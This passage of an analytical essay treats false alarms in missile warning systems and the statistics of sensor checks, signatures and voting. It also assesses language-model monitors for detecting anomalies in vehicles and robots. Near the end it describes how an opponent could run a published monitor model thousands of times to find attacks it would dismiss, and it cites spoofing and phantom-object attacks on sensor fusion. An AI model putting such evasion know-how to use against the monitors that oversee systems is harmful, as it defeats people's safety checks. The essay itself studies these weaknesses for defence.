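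Suppose a radar first detects an object at 3,000 km and measures its range again 10 seconds later, with an error of about 1 km each time. The filter assumes a missile approaching at 6 km a second, give or take 0.5, so it predicts a range of 2,940 km. The expected variance is (0.5 × 10)² + 1² + 1² = 27 km². The moon approached Thule at only about 0.1 km a second, so it would appear at 2,999 km:

Z = (2,999 − 2,940)² / 27 = 59² / 27 ≈ 129

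That is far above 6.63. A missile flying at 5.5 km a second would appear at 2,945 km and score only 25/27, or about 0.9. The timing error that made the moon look close would not affect the test, because it shifts both ranges by the same amount.

The test works here only because the filter started with a narrow estimate of a missile's speed. If that estimate had a standard deviation of 5 km a second, the expected variance would be 2,502 km² and the moon would score 1.4. The filter would then estimate the moon's speed and track it. To prevent this, engineers would need either a separate rule that no missile moves so slowly or several filters running in parallel, one for each kind of object. Parallel filters would cover only the kinds of object that somebody had thought of.

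The program's response to a failed measurement also matters. The method in *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), which locates moving radio devices, discards any measurement above the 99 percent threshold. This is sensible when the target has already been identified, because one stray reading should not distort the estimate. In a warning system that has mistaken the moon for a missile, it could hide the mistake, because the filter would discard the moon's later echoes and keep predicting the flight of a missile that no measurement supported. The program therefore has to count its rejections and treat the missile report as doubtful when there are too many.

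One failed test is not enough to reject a track, because a real missile fails a 99 percent test about once in 100 measurements. Over 20 measurements, it has an 18 percent chance of failing at least once. Adding up the 20 scores is safer. If each measurement covers one quantity, the sum should stay below 37.6 for 99 percent of real tracks.

Discarding measurements also causes a less obvious problem, which Or describes. Engineers often tune a filter by checking that the average Z equals the number of quantities measured. If they average only the accepted measurements, they leave out the largest scores. With two quantities and a threshold that accepts 95 percent of good measurements, Or's formula gives an average of 1.69 instead of 2. The low average makes it look as if the filter expects too much noise, so an automatic tuning program would reduce S. A smaller S makes the test stricter, so it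 rejects more good measurements.

If the program rescaled all of S until the accepted scores averaged 2, it would reject about 12 percent of good measurements instead of 5. With a 99 percent threshold, the rate would rise only from 1 to 1.3 percent. The bias is small for a loose threshold, but with a strict one it could cause a warning system to discard good data on a real missile.

### Why the 1995 rocket would pass

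While a rocket's motor is burning, its exact thrust is unknown, so a filter has to allow for a range of accelerations. If their standard deviation is 20 meters per second squared, this adds ½ × 20 × 10² = 1,000 m, or 1 km, of uncertainty in position over 10 seconds. With radar noise of 0.5 km, the expected variance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 km². A rocket whose acceleration differed from a Trident's by 20 meters per second squared would be 1 km from its predicted position and would score only 1²/1.25 = 0.8.

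Forden and colleagues found that the Black Brant's fourth stage matched a Trident's second stage in speed and altitude, so the real innovations (the differences between measured and predicted values) may have been about this small. After the motor stopped, gravity determined the rocket's path, as it does for a missile or a dead rocket body, so a filter would have predicted all three paths accurately. It could also have calculated where the rocket would land, but the Russians could not have used that to determine whether it carried a warhead meant to explode high above the Earth.

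The simulated attack of 1979 would also have passed if the simulation had used realistic equations of motion. A careless simulation might leave out sensor noise, and its tracks would then fit too well. Z would stay close to zero, whereas the sum of 20 scores from a real object falls below 8.3 only 1 percent of the time. A program could flag such a track, but a good test scenario would include the noise.

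This test is better suited to sunlight on clouds. It would probably have distinguished a bright patch of cloud from a climbing plume within a minute or two, if the satellite's sensor was precise enough to detect the movement.

### Errors that grow slowly

These tests have a more recent use in satellite navigation. Spoofing means transmitting false signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. A phone or vehicle can check for it by predicting its movement from inertial sensors. These measure acceleration and rotation, and the false signals do not affect them. According to *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier studies found that even systems combining several sensors may be vulnerable to spoofing that fits plausible vehicle motion, the same weakness that the Norwegian rocket would have exposed.

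For example, suppose the false position drifts slowly, by 0.5 m a second, and each second the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of the innovation. The filter follows the drift, so the innovation settles at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 m on average. If normal noise has a standard deviation of 5 m, the drift raises the average Z only from 1 to 1.25, even though the position is 300 m wrong after 10 minutes.

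Averaging makes a steady drift easier to detect because random errors mostly cancel out. Over 25 measurements, noise alone should leave an average innovation within a meter or two of zero, so 2.5 m would begin to stand out. One study covered in the survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) compares averages from the two sources in this way. The method had a low false-alarm rate, but the researchers never tested it on spoofed signals, so its miss rate is unknown. They also expected each phone model to need its own threshold because the inertial sensors differ. Another team in the survey tested the innovations directly and acknowledged that keeping false alarms rare was a challenge.

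### Two sensors and a shared cause

If two sensors fail independently, the chance that both give a false alarm in the same period is the product of their false-alarm rates. If each rate is 1 percent, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that affects every sensor at once. For a false-alarm rate *p*, the joint rate for two sensors is approximately

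P(both) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

The first term is the shared cause, and it shrinks only in proportion to *p*. It soon dominates:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Two sensors agree falsely | Three sensors agree falsely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

At 10 percent, a second sensor still cuts false warnings by a factor of about 9, but a third adds almost nothing, so the money for it would be better spent on finding the shared cause.

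The same reasoning changes Marsh's estimate that independent false alarms would overlap once in 19,467 years. If only 1 percent of alarms had a cause that misled both kinds of sensor, a double alarm would occur about once a century at her rate of one alarm a year.

Someone can also deliberately cause different sensors to make the same error. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), researchers used 400 recorded driving scenes to simulate false objects that appeared in the same place to a car's camera and lidar. The false objects deceived the program that combined the two sensors' data 85.5 percent of the time.

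### What cameras and lidar miss together

A camera and lidar can both miss the same object, although designers often assume that they make up for each other's failures. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared which of 187,544 real objects a camera-only program and a lidar-only program found in the same recorded scenes. Both found 37.8 percent, only the camera program found 8.6 percent, only the lidar program found 22.4 percent, and neither found 31.2 percent.

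The camera program therefore missed 53.6 percent of the objects and the lidar program missed 39.8 percent. If the misses were independent, both programs would have missed 0.536 × 0.398, or 21.3 percent. Repeating this calculation at each distance gives:

| Distance from the car | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% |
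| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Distance explains some of the shared misses, because far objects are harder for both sensors to detect. But joint misses are also more common than expected within every distance band, so there must be other shared causes. An obstruction could hide an object from both sensors, and small objects are probably harder for both to detect.

These figures cover only missed detections, because the researchers started from a list of real objects and did not measure how often both programs reported something that was not there. The figures would also change with different programs. They are still useful evidence against multiplying two sensors' error rates just because the sensors rely on different physics.

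### Voting

A system with several sensors needs a rule for combining them. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time and misses a real event 10 percent of the time, with all errors independent:

| Rule for raising a warning | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 10% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |

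With two sensors, requiring both to agree reduces false detections but increases missed ones, and accepting a detection from either does the reverse. In Cao and colleagues' study, requiring both programs to agree would have discarded the 31 percent of real objects that only one program found. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error.

A third sensor also helps to identify which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a disagreement between a camera and a radar shows that something is abnormal, but not always which of them is wrong. The paper suggests using predictions from earlier measurements as additional evidence. A tracking filter could then act as a third vote, although it would share the errors of whichever sensor supplied its earlier data.

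The inputs compared in a vote must also come from separate sources. In 1979, the command posts' screens all showed the same simulated attack, so a program that took a vote among them would have confirmed the attack as real.

### When silence counts

When a sensor reports nothing, that should count as a vote against an event only if the sensor could have detected the event. For example, a voting program checking a reported missile launch from Montana should leave a Soviet radar out of the vote until the missile should have risen above the radar's horizon.

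The same problem arises on roads. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examined how mirrors can make lidar report obstacles that do not exist, and considered checking the lidar against a camera. But cameras often miss real obstacles in the dark, so a simple check would reject them as false. Reflective road signs cause the opposite disagreement because they are easy to see on camera but may return few lidar points. The researchers also tried a thermal camera, which showed only the background temperature where the lidar had reported a vehicle. That check works in the dark, but it would presumably be weaker for an obstacle at the same temperature as its surroundings.

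A camera's failure to detect an object is stronger evidence that nothing is there at close range than at long range. In Cao and colleagues' data, when the lidar program found a real object within 10 m, the camera program missed it 16 percent of the time. Beyond 50 m, it missed about 50 percent. If the camera program almost never reports an object where there is none, its failure to detect one multiplies the odds of a real obstacle by a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.16 for near objects and 0.5 for far ones.

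The researchers turned this kind of information into a map that estimates each sensor's reliability from distance, direction and the density of lidar points. Adding the map to four existing programs that combined camera and lidar data improved their average precision by up to 1.3 points. The gain is modest, but engineers can inspect the map before anyone relies on it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

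For missile warning, a similar map would record which launch areas each satellite and radar could cover at any given moment. In 1995 it would have shown that the lack of a launch detection from Russian satellites was strong evidence against missiles from American land bases but very weak evidence against missiles from submarines.

Repeated scans can also share a cause of error. According to Forden and colleagues, American warning satellites scan the Earth about once every 10 seconds. If each scan had a 20 percent chance of missing a plume, and the misses were independent, all six scans in a minute would miss it only once in 15,625 launches. But if thick cloud hid the plume, all six could miss it.

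### Signatures, labels and separate networks

The simulated attack and the faulty chip had little to do with what was in the sky, so the best way to catch them is to check where the data came from. Engineers can track this in several ways.

A digital signature lets a receiver verify the sender. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a number, the signature, from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key produced it. If a single digit of the message changes afterwards, the signature no longer matches. In 2018, the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), applied this check to public emergency warnings. According to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*, broadcasters and others who relay the warnings must set their equipment to reject alerts with invalid signatures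 or with expiry times outside the allowed limits.

A digital signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. If the Thule radar had signed the false alarm caused by the moon, and the Soviet satellite had signed the one caused by sunlight, both signatures would have been valid.

Labels can mark data as live or simulated, but they have to stay attached to the data at every step between the source and the screen. That is hard to ensure in a large system. NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO. In the 5 March 1980 incident, a simulated target was lost among real ones inside a single radar station. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum, the computer had "mis-correlated" it, which suggests that the error arose while the program was matching detections to targets.

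If a label disappears, treating the data as live lets a test cause a false alarm, as happened that day, but treating them as simulated could suppress a real attack. It is safer to require an explicit label on both live and simulated data and treat anything else as unknown. The two labels should also differ in many bits, so that one wrong bit cannot make a test look like an attack. If the signature covers the label as well as the data, nobody can remove or change the label without invalidating the signature.

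Mixed data are harder to label. A program might build one track from both simulated and real echoes. Marking the whole track as simulated would prevent a false alarm but could also hide a real missile launched during an exercise.

Testing on separate computers avoids much of this because test data has no route to the live screens. Hart and Goldwater describe NORAD's new test facility as "electrically and physically separated" from Cheyenne Mountain. Such a separation depends on correct wiring. After the 1980 alarms, Air Force engineers checked more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires and corrected errors in both the wiring and its documentation.

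Exercises are also not fully separated from the live system, because crews have to practice on the equipment they would use in an attack. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, describes an 18-person Air Force unit that reconfigures the live warning network for tests and exercises about 150 times a year. At least six members of the unit work on each one, and all participants stay on a conference call.

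According to Smith, no exercise under the unit's supervision has gone wrong since 1980. This is the unit's own account, and his article also says that command centers notified the president in 1979, which the declassified record does not support. Even if none has gone wrong, 30 years at that pace would be 4,500 exercises, and that many without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,500, or one every ten years.

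### Checking a message from end to end

The remaining check is for errors that arise in transmission. The simplest version adds one parity bit to each group of bits, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. In a cyclic redundancy check, the sender treats the bits as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed pattern using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder to the message.

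The false digits of 1980, mostly 2s but also a 6 and a 9, show the difference between the two. If each digit traveled as four bits, a parity bit and a small three-bit check (using the pattern 1011) would have given these results:

| Digit received instead of 0 | Bits | Parity check | Remainder (should be 000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0010 | error found | 110, error found |
| 6 | 0110 | error missed | 001, error found |
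| 9 | 1001 | error missed | 110, error found |

A parity check misses the 6 and the 9 because two wrong bits leave the number of 1s even. NORAD installed both kinds of check after the alarms.

Neither check helps if the sender calculates it after the message is damaged. NORAD's message-tracing programs covered that gap. GAO also reports that NORAD's commander began to release all outgoing warning messages, which put a person's decision between the computers and the other command posts.

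### Which checks would have stopped the errors of 1979 and 1980

The checks protect against different mistakes, and none of them covers every case:

| Check | Simulated attack, November 1979 | Test data sent as real, 6 March 1980 | Faulty chip, June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test computers | Yes | No, the test used the live network | No |
| Label for simulated data | Yes, if it survived | No, if the switch also set the label | No, the data were not from a test |
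| Sensor's signature required for every reported missile | Yes | No, the station could have signed the test data | Yes |
| End-to-end message check | No | No | Yes, if calculated before the chip |

The third row is the most useful of the four because it could have stopped both alarms that led to threat assessment conferences. A computer would not have displayed 200 missiles unless it had signed sensor reports of 200 missiles. This automates the officers' check of the direct lines from the satellites and radars. Signing the reports was hardly practical in 1979, because cryptographers had invented public-key signatures only a few years earlier, but it would be straightforward now.

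The entry for November 1979 assumes that the test computer did not hold the sensors' real keys, but engineers who want a realistic test may be tempted to copy those keys onto it.

### A drill in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, during a staff drill, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The equipment worked as designed, but one officer misread a label.

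According to the FCC's preliminary report, reprinted in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018), a supervisor telephoned the warning officers at 8:05 a.m., pretending to be the US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It included the words "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE" but also "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The officer at the alert terminal believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the computer displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

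The state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), put more of the blame on the officer in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. He reported that everyone else had clearly heard the word "exercise", and that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Oliveira presented "This is not a drill" as something the officer claimed to have heard, but the FCC confirmed that the phrase was in the recording. The message had two contradictory labels, and the officer believed the wrong one. A program that required exactly one label would have rejected the recording.

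According to Oliveira, the software also had "Test missile alert", which went only to the agency, in the same drop-down menu as "Missile alert", which went to the public. On the drill's checklist, staff were to simulate the sirens and the calls to the counties, but the step for the alert system was marked "Actual", presumably because they were to send a real test message through it. One wrong selection was enough to turn the drill into a public warning, much as one wrong switch in Australia had sent out test data as real in 1980.

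The confirmation question added no independent check, because an officer who believed that missiles were coming would answer "yes" for the same reason he had chosen the live alert. Oliveira recommended that the question name the action, as in "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would help someone who had clicked the wrong line by accident, but this officer intended to send a real warning.

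His other proposal, a supervisor's password, would have involved a second person. Nicole McGinnis, an FCC official, told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person thought the attack was real. She also said that phone companies and broadcasters had no discretion to question an alert. Checking the message's signature would not have helped them, because the message really did come from the agency.

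The staff had practiced the checklist successfully 26 times. That was weak evidence of safety, because even with a 4 percent chance of an error in each drill, 26 successes in a row would happen about a third of the time.

The agency knew within minutes that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system. Its checklist had no procedure for a false alert, and its staff wrongly believed they needed to consult the federal emergency agency first. They could cancel the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but didn't notify people who had already received it that it was false.

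## Can a machine supply the knowledge of the world that people used?

Neither a tracking filter nor a digital signature could have shown a Russian radar crew that Norway planned to launch a research rocket, or shown Petrov how many missiles to expect in a surprise attack, because those facts are not in the sensor data. A computer can look up a planned launch if somebody has entered it in a list. Judging how an enemy would behave takes broader knowledge, which engineers have begun to look for in language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text.

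### Matching a track to an announced launch

A matching program would compare each new track with a list of announced launches. It would check whether the object came from an announced place at an announced time, was heading for the announced impact area and was about the right size. Thule's technicians did something similar by hand when they used astronomers' tables to decide when to switch on the moon filter.

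Governments already exchange much of this information. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, describe the main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | Apparently still observed |
| US–Russian memorandum, 2000 | Space launches, and ballistic missiles that fly both farther and higher than 500 km | 24 hours | Never implemented |
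| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles | None fixed | 145 countries, not including China |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours | Patchy compliance |

Under the 1988 agreement, a notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and stays valid for four days. Notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The agreement has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. Members of the Hague Code are expected to give the general class of the rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the direction, but need not give an impact area. They upload their notices to an online platform managed by Austria.

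The Code's gaps became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific in July, and according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), the US State Department complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too few details. On 11 August, 41 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's ambassador rejected their statement as "political". For a matching program, the missing details would matter more than the short notice, because a computer can load a complete entry in seconds.

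None of these arrangements would clearly have covered the 1995 rocket. The 1988 agreement did not apply to it, and the Code did not yet exist. Even now, the Code might not cover such a rocket, because it does not firmly define "ballistic missile" or "space launch vehicle", and a research rocket that falls back to Earth is not obviously either one.

Suppose that Norway's notice had nevertheless been in a Russian database. The rocket left the announced site during the announced hours, and it climbed so steeply that a program could have traced it back to roughly the right place. The notice covered 189 hours, or 2.2 percent of a year. If a hostile submarine might have been anywhere in a million square kilometers of sea (an invented figure), it would have been within 50 km of the site about 0.8 percent of the time. The chance that an attack unconnected with the notice would match both the time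 and the place is then

189/8,760 × 7,854/1,000,000 ≈ 0.00017

or about 1 in 5,900. A match would therefore have been very strong evidence that this was the announced rocket.

But Norway had sent its notice to the foreign embassies in Oslo, so an attacker could have read it and fired from the same place during the same hours. If one attacker in ten did so, about one real attack in ten would match the notice, and a match would be much weaker evidence that a launch was harmless. Alberque and colleagues see a similar problem in the India–Pakistan agreement, which allows several launches in one window and so could raise fears that an attack is mixed in with a test.

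The other two checks would have been harder. The notice omitted the rocket's size and peak altitude, so the program would have needed another source for how a Black Brant XII flies. Most accounts put the landing near Spitsbergen, roughly 600 km short of the announced area. If they are right, a strict program might have reported a mismatch and increased the alarm.

The lack of a matching notice for a track is only weak evidence of an attack. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before crashing. Nobody can announce an accident in advance, and India did not acknowledge this one for 48 hours. A notice doesn't prove that a launch is harmless either. In 2024, Russia notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

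### A car that slowed down for the moon

In July 2021, 61 years after the moon set off the alarm at Thule, a Tesla driver named Jordan Nelson posted a video of his car repeatedly mistaking a low moon for a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* identifies the software as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must supervise it at all times. The moon looked unusually yellow that night, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, and Nelson said the car slowed noticeably but not hard.

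A table of the moon's positions could prevent this mistake, because a program could combine it with the car's clock, position and heading to calculate where the moon should appear in the camera's picture. But billboards and Burger King signs had also fooled the software, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, and an almanac wouldn't list those. Human drivers don't need such a list because they know what billboards are for.

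### Putting the scene into words

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tried to give a machine this kind of knowledge in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. They studied "semantic anomalies", which are familiar objects in a setting that changes what they mean. For example, a car may correctly detect switched-off traffic lights being carried by a truck but be wrong to stop for them.

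Their monitor ran twice a second. An object detector first turned the camera image into a list of phrases, such as a stop sign "on a billboard". A program then put the list into a prompt instructing a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene could cause the car to make an error.

In a driving simulator, the language-model monitor caught 92 percent of 50 anomalies. A conventional detector based on the object detector's uncertainty caught 30 percent, and one based on Mahalanobis distance caught 48 percent. But the language model also falsely flagged 22 percent of ordinary observations, and 46 percent in the scenes with normal traffic lights.

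The 92 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view. In the same scenes, the monitor wrongly flagged 12 percent of ordinary observations. Random flags at that rate would hit at least one of ten observations, or five seconds of driving, 72 percent of the time:

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

A further test is better evidence that the model could reason about the scenes. When the researchers replaced the object detector's phrases with perfect descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and its false flags fell to 8 percent, so most of the earlier errors had evidently come from the detector's descriptions.

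This dependence would matter in a warning system. In a separate test, the language model flagged 9 percent of the object detector's mistakes, while the uncertainty-based detector flagged 80 percent at a similar rate of false flags. In 1983, the Soviet computer would have described the sunlit clouds as missile launches. A language model given that description could have flagged the number of launches as questionable, but nothing in the description would have indicated clouds.

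### Reasoning before there is an emergency

Step-by-step reasoning is slow. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore used a fast detector to decide when to call on a slow model. The fast stage turns the description of a scene into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the new embedding *e* with stored embeddings *e*ᵢ from the robot's normal operation. The simplest score is

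s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. If the closest stored scene has a similarity of 0.95, the score is −0.95. If the closest has a similarity of 0.6, the score is −0.6, and a threshold of −0.8 would flag the new scene. The researchers set their threshold so that 95 percent of normal scenes would pass.

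This stage ran 20 times a second on a small computer. When it flagged an anomaly, a larger model decided whether it was dangerous. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, was right about 90 percent of the anomalies in written scenarios for a flying taxi, but took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer in the hardware tests.

The drone's flight plan kept every emergency landing site within reach until the model's answer arrived. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the site that the model chose. Two planners that did not allow for the delay succeeded in 15 and 23 percent of flights. However, the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 meters a second, the drone would cover about 4 meters in that time, but 47 meters in 18.9 seconds.

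In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) did the slow reasoning before an emergency. During normal operation, a model lists general dangers, such as "High Temperature", and the program stores an embedding of each. In an emergency, the program only has to measure how similar the current scene is to each danger. That took 0.011 seconds on a drone, compared with 4 to 16 seconds to produce the list.

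The researchers compared this with asking a reasoning model on the spot. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of dangerous scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes passed.

| Method | Boat | Car | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored dangers, Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Stored dangers, Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Stored dangers, OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
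| o3-mini, asked on the spot | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked on the spot | 76% | 86% | 85% |

The stored dangers give the best result in every column, but with a different embedding model each time. Engineers who had to choose one model in advance would average 86 percent at best, against 84 percent for o3-mini, so the advantage is mainly speed.

Preparing in advance would suit missile warning well. Engineers could ask a model for everything that might resemble a launch and spend months working out how each item would look to their sensors. Such a list alone probably would not have been enough in 1983, because the Soviet designers already knew about sunlight but had not predicted how it would look that afternoon in Montana.

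### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors use vision-language models, which take images directly, so they do not need a separate program to describe the scene. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that, after extra training, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters caught 90.8 percent of anomalous driving images, with an overall accuracy of 93.8 percent.

Such models can also run much faster than GPT-4 did in 2024. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the time for one check from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing the model's weights with fewer bits. But with one 4-bit format, the model was competitive on still images and caught only 10.6 percent of anomalies in video. An engineer who retested the compressed model only on still images could have missed this failure before installing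 it.

Where half a second is still too slow, engineers can use a detector that doesn't rely on language. *RC-NF* (2026) describes one for robot arms that learns how the robot and the objects around it normally move, and flags departures within 100 milliseconds. Ships allow much more time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports that models answering in under 10 seconds understood harbor scenes nearly as well as slower ones, and cites evidence that a remote operator may need more than 20 seconds to take control anyway.

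*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most relevant to false warnings, because it covered both kinds of error. In some of the generated videos, a car reacted to something harmless, such as a stop sign in an advertisement. In others, the car ignored a real danger that looked unusual, such as a charged fire hose across the road. The model received each video up to a point before the outcome and chose what the car should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. A second step compared that choice with what the car did.

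The monitor judged 83 percent of 235 clips correctly, compared with 74.5 percent when the same model judged the whole video directly. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, in which the car had been fooled, but only 19 of 40 unfamiliar dangers that the car had ignored. In a warning center, failing to recognize an unfamiliar danger could mean explaining away a real attack, as Lieutenant Tyler did when the Opana radar crew telephoned him in 1941.

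The study used a model with 27 billion parameters, which its developers have published for anyone to run. Larger models might do better on the ignored dangers, so 19 out of 40 may not be the best the method can do.

Its median delay was 46.9 seconds, and one clip in ten took longer than 110 seconds. That is far too slow to stop a car, but Petrov took at least two minutes to report. Marsh estimates that a president facing a submarine-launched missile would have at most 2.5 minutes after the second detection. The median check would use nearly a third of that time, and the slowest tenth would use about three quarters or more.

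Calibration remains a harder problem than speed. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 90 percent probability happen 90 percent of the time. Engineers can measure and correct calibration with recorded examples, but the correction applies only to inputs like those examples, and a warning system would most need a reliable probability for inputs unlike them. *SentryVLA* (2026), which describes a monitor for robots, limits its calibration claims to inputs like its recorded examples and treats its results on out-of-distribution inputs as experiments with no formal guarantee.

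### Five missiles as a rule

A current language model asked about Petrov's screen could readily answer that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. That is an assumption about an opponent's plans, though it sounds like a fact about the world. It would be wrong if an attack began with one high-altitude explosion to blind the radars, as Russian planners feared in 1995, or if a single crew launched without authorization.

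An opponent could exploit the rule too. In the earlier example, 2 percent of real attacks and 40 percent of false alarms showed only five missiles, for a likelihood ratio of 1/20. If an attacker learned that the defender's program discounts small numbers, and so opened with five missiles 80 percent of the time, the ratio would become 0.8/0.4, or 2. Seeing five missiles should then double the odds of a real attack, but the program would still divide the odds by 20.

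People can make the same mistake, but an opponent could not test attacks on Petrov in advance. If a warning center built its monitor on a published model, an opponent could run a copy thousands of times to look for the attack the monitor was most likely to dismiss. Every center that used the same model would also share the weakness, so they could all fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure.

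### Why the famous cases make a poor test

Giving a language model the data from the false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1983 and 1995 would be a poor test of whether it can recognize one, even though the model would probably do very well.

Newspapers, books and websites have retold Petrov's story for decades, so a model's training text almost certainly includes it, along with the answer. Researchers call this contamination. A model that recalled the story and a model that reasoned from the evidence would both answer "false alarm", so a correct answer would hardly distinguish them. Changing the names and dates might not prevent recall, since a new satellite system reporting five missiles from one American base would still be recognizable.

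The correct answer in all of these incidents is also "false alarm", so a program that always printed that would get a perfect score on them but would dismiss a real attack.

Contamination could also affect a model in use. Popular versions of the story present doubt as heroic, and many mention that ground radar had detected nothing, which was no evidence either way in the first minutes. A model that learned from these retellings might discount a warning too readily and might cite the lack of radar detection as a reason.

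Driving research has the same difficulty. Elhafsi and colleagues recreated Tesla failures that were already on the web, and 42 of the 112 scenarios that Adejumo and colleagues wrote come from documented incidents. Adejumo and colleagues also measured a related effect. Their model scored 93.6 percent when they trained it on some versions of a scenario and tested it on others, but about 73 percent when they held back whole groups of scenarios. The difference came from familiarity with the scenarios, and it could be larger for a famous incident.

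### What a fair test would need

Testers would need new cases that they keep private and that end at the moment of decision. Adejumo and colleagues found that one model, InternVL3.5, chose the expected action in 22 of 72 clips when it saw only the early part, and in 39 when it saw the whole clip, including what the car went on to do. A summary written after a false alarm can also give away the outcome, by mentioning only the clues that turned out to matter, so testers should supply all the messages an officer would have received.

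Testing a model on pairs of cases that differ in one fact would show whether it had used that fact. The odds below start from the calm-period example, where the odds that a warning is real are 1 to 1,000. The third row assumes that 20 percent of attacks would start with a handful of missiles. The last row assumes that radar would show matching tracks in 95 percent of real attacks and in 1 of every 10,000 false alarms.

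| Warning of five missiles, and | Odds of a real attack |
|---|---|
| Radar silent after 3 minutes | 1 to 20,000 |
| Radar silent after the missiles should be visible | 1 to 400,000 |
| Radar silent after 3 minutes, opponent known to practice small opening strikes | 1 to 2,000 |
| Radar tracks five objects where the missiles should be | about 1 to 2 |

A model that had only memorized the story would tend to answer "false alarm" in all four rows. One that could interpret the evidence should give very different probabilities across the rows and recommend the most caution in the last row.

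The test would also need many simulated attacks that the model should treat as real. If it dismissed none of 300, testers could be 95 percent confident that it would dismiss fewer than about 1 percent of such attacks, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This calculation holds only if the 300 attacks are separate situations. Adejumo and colleagues' 235 clips came from 15 families of scenarios, and in the variant with marked decision times, one family involving a painted mural accounted for half of the monitor's 42 errors.

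Even then, testers would have to decide what a real attack looks like without a recorded nuclear attack to copy. If they assumed that every attack began with hundreds of missiles, a model could get a perfect score and still classify an attack that began with five as a false alarm.

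## What should an automated system do once an input is flagged?

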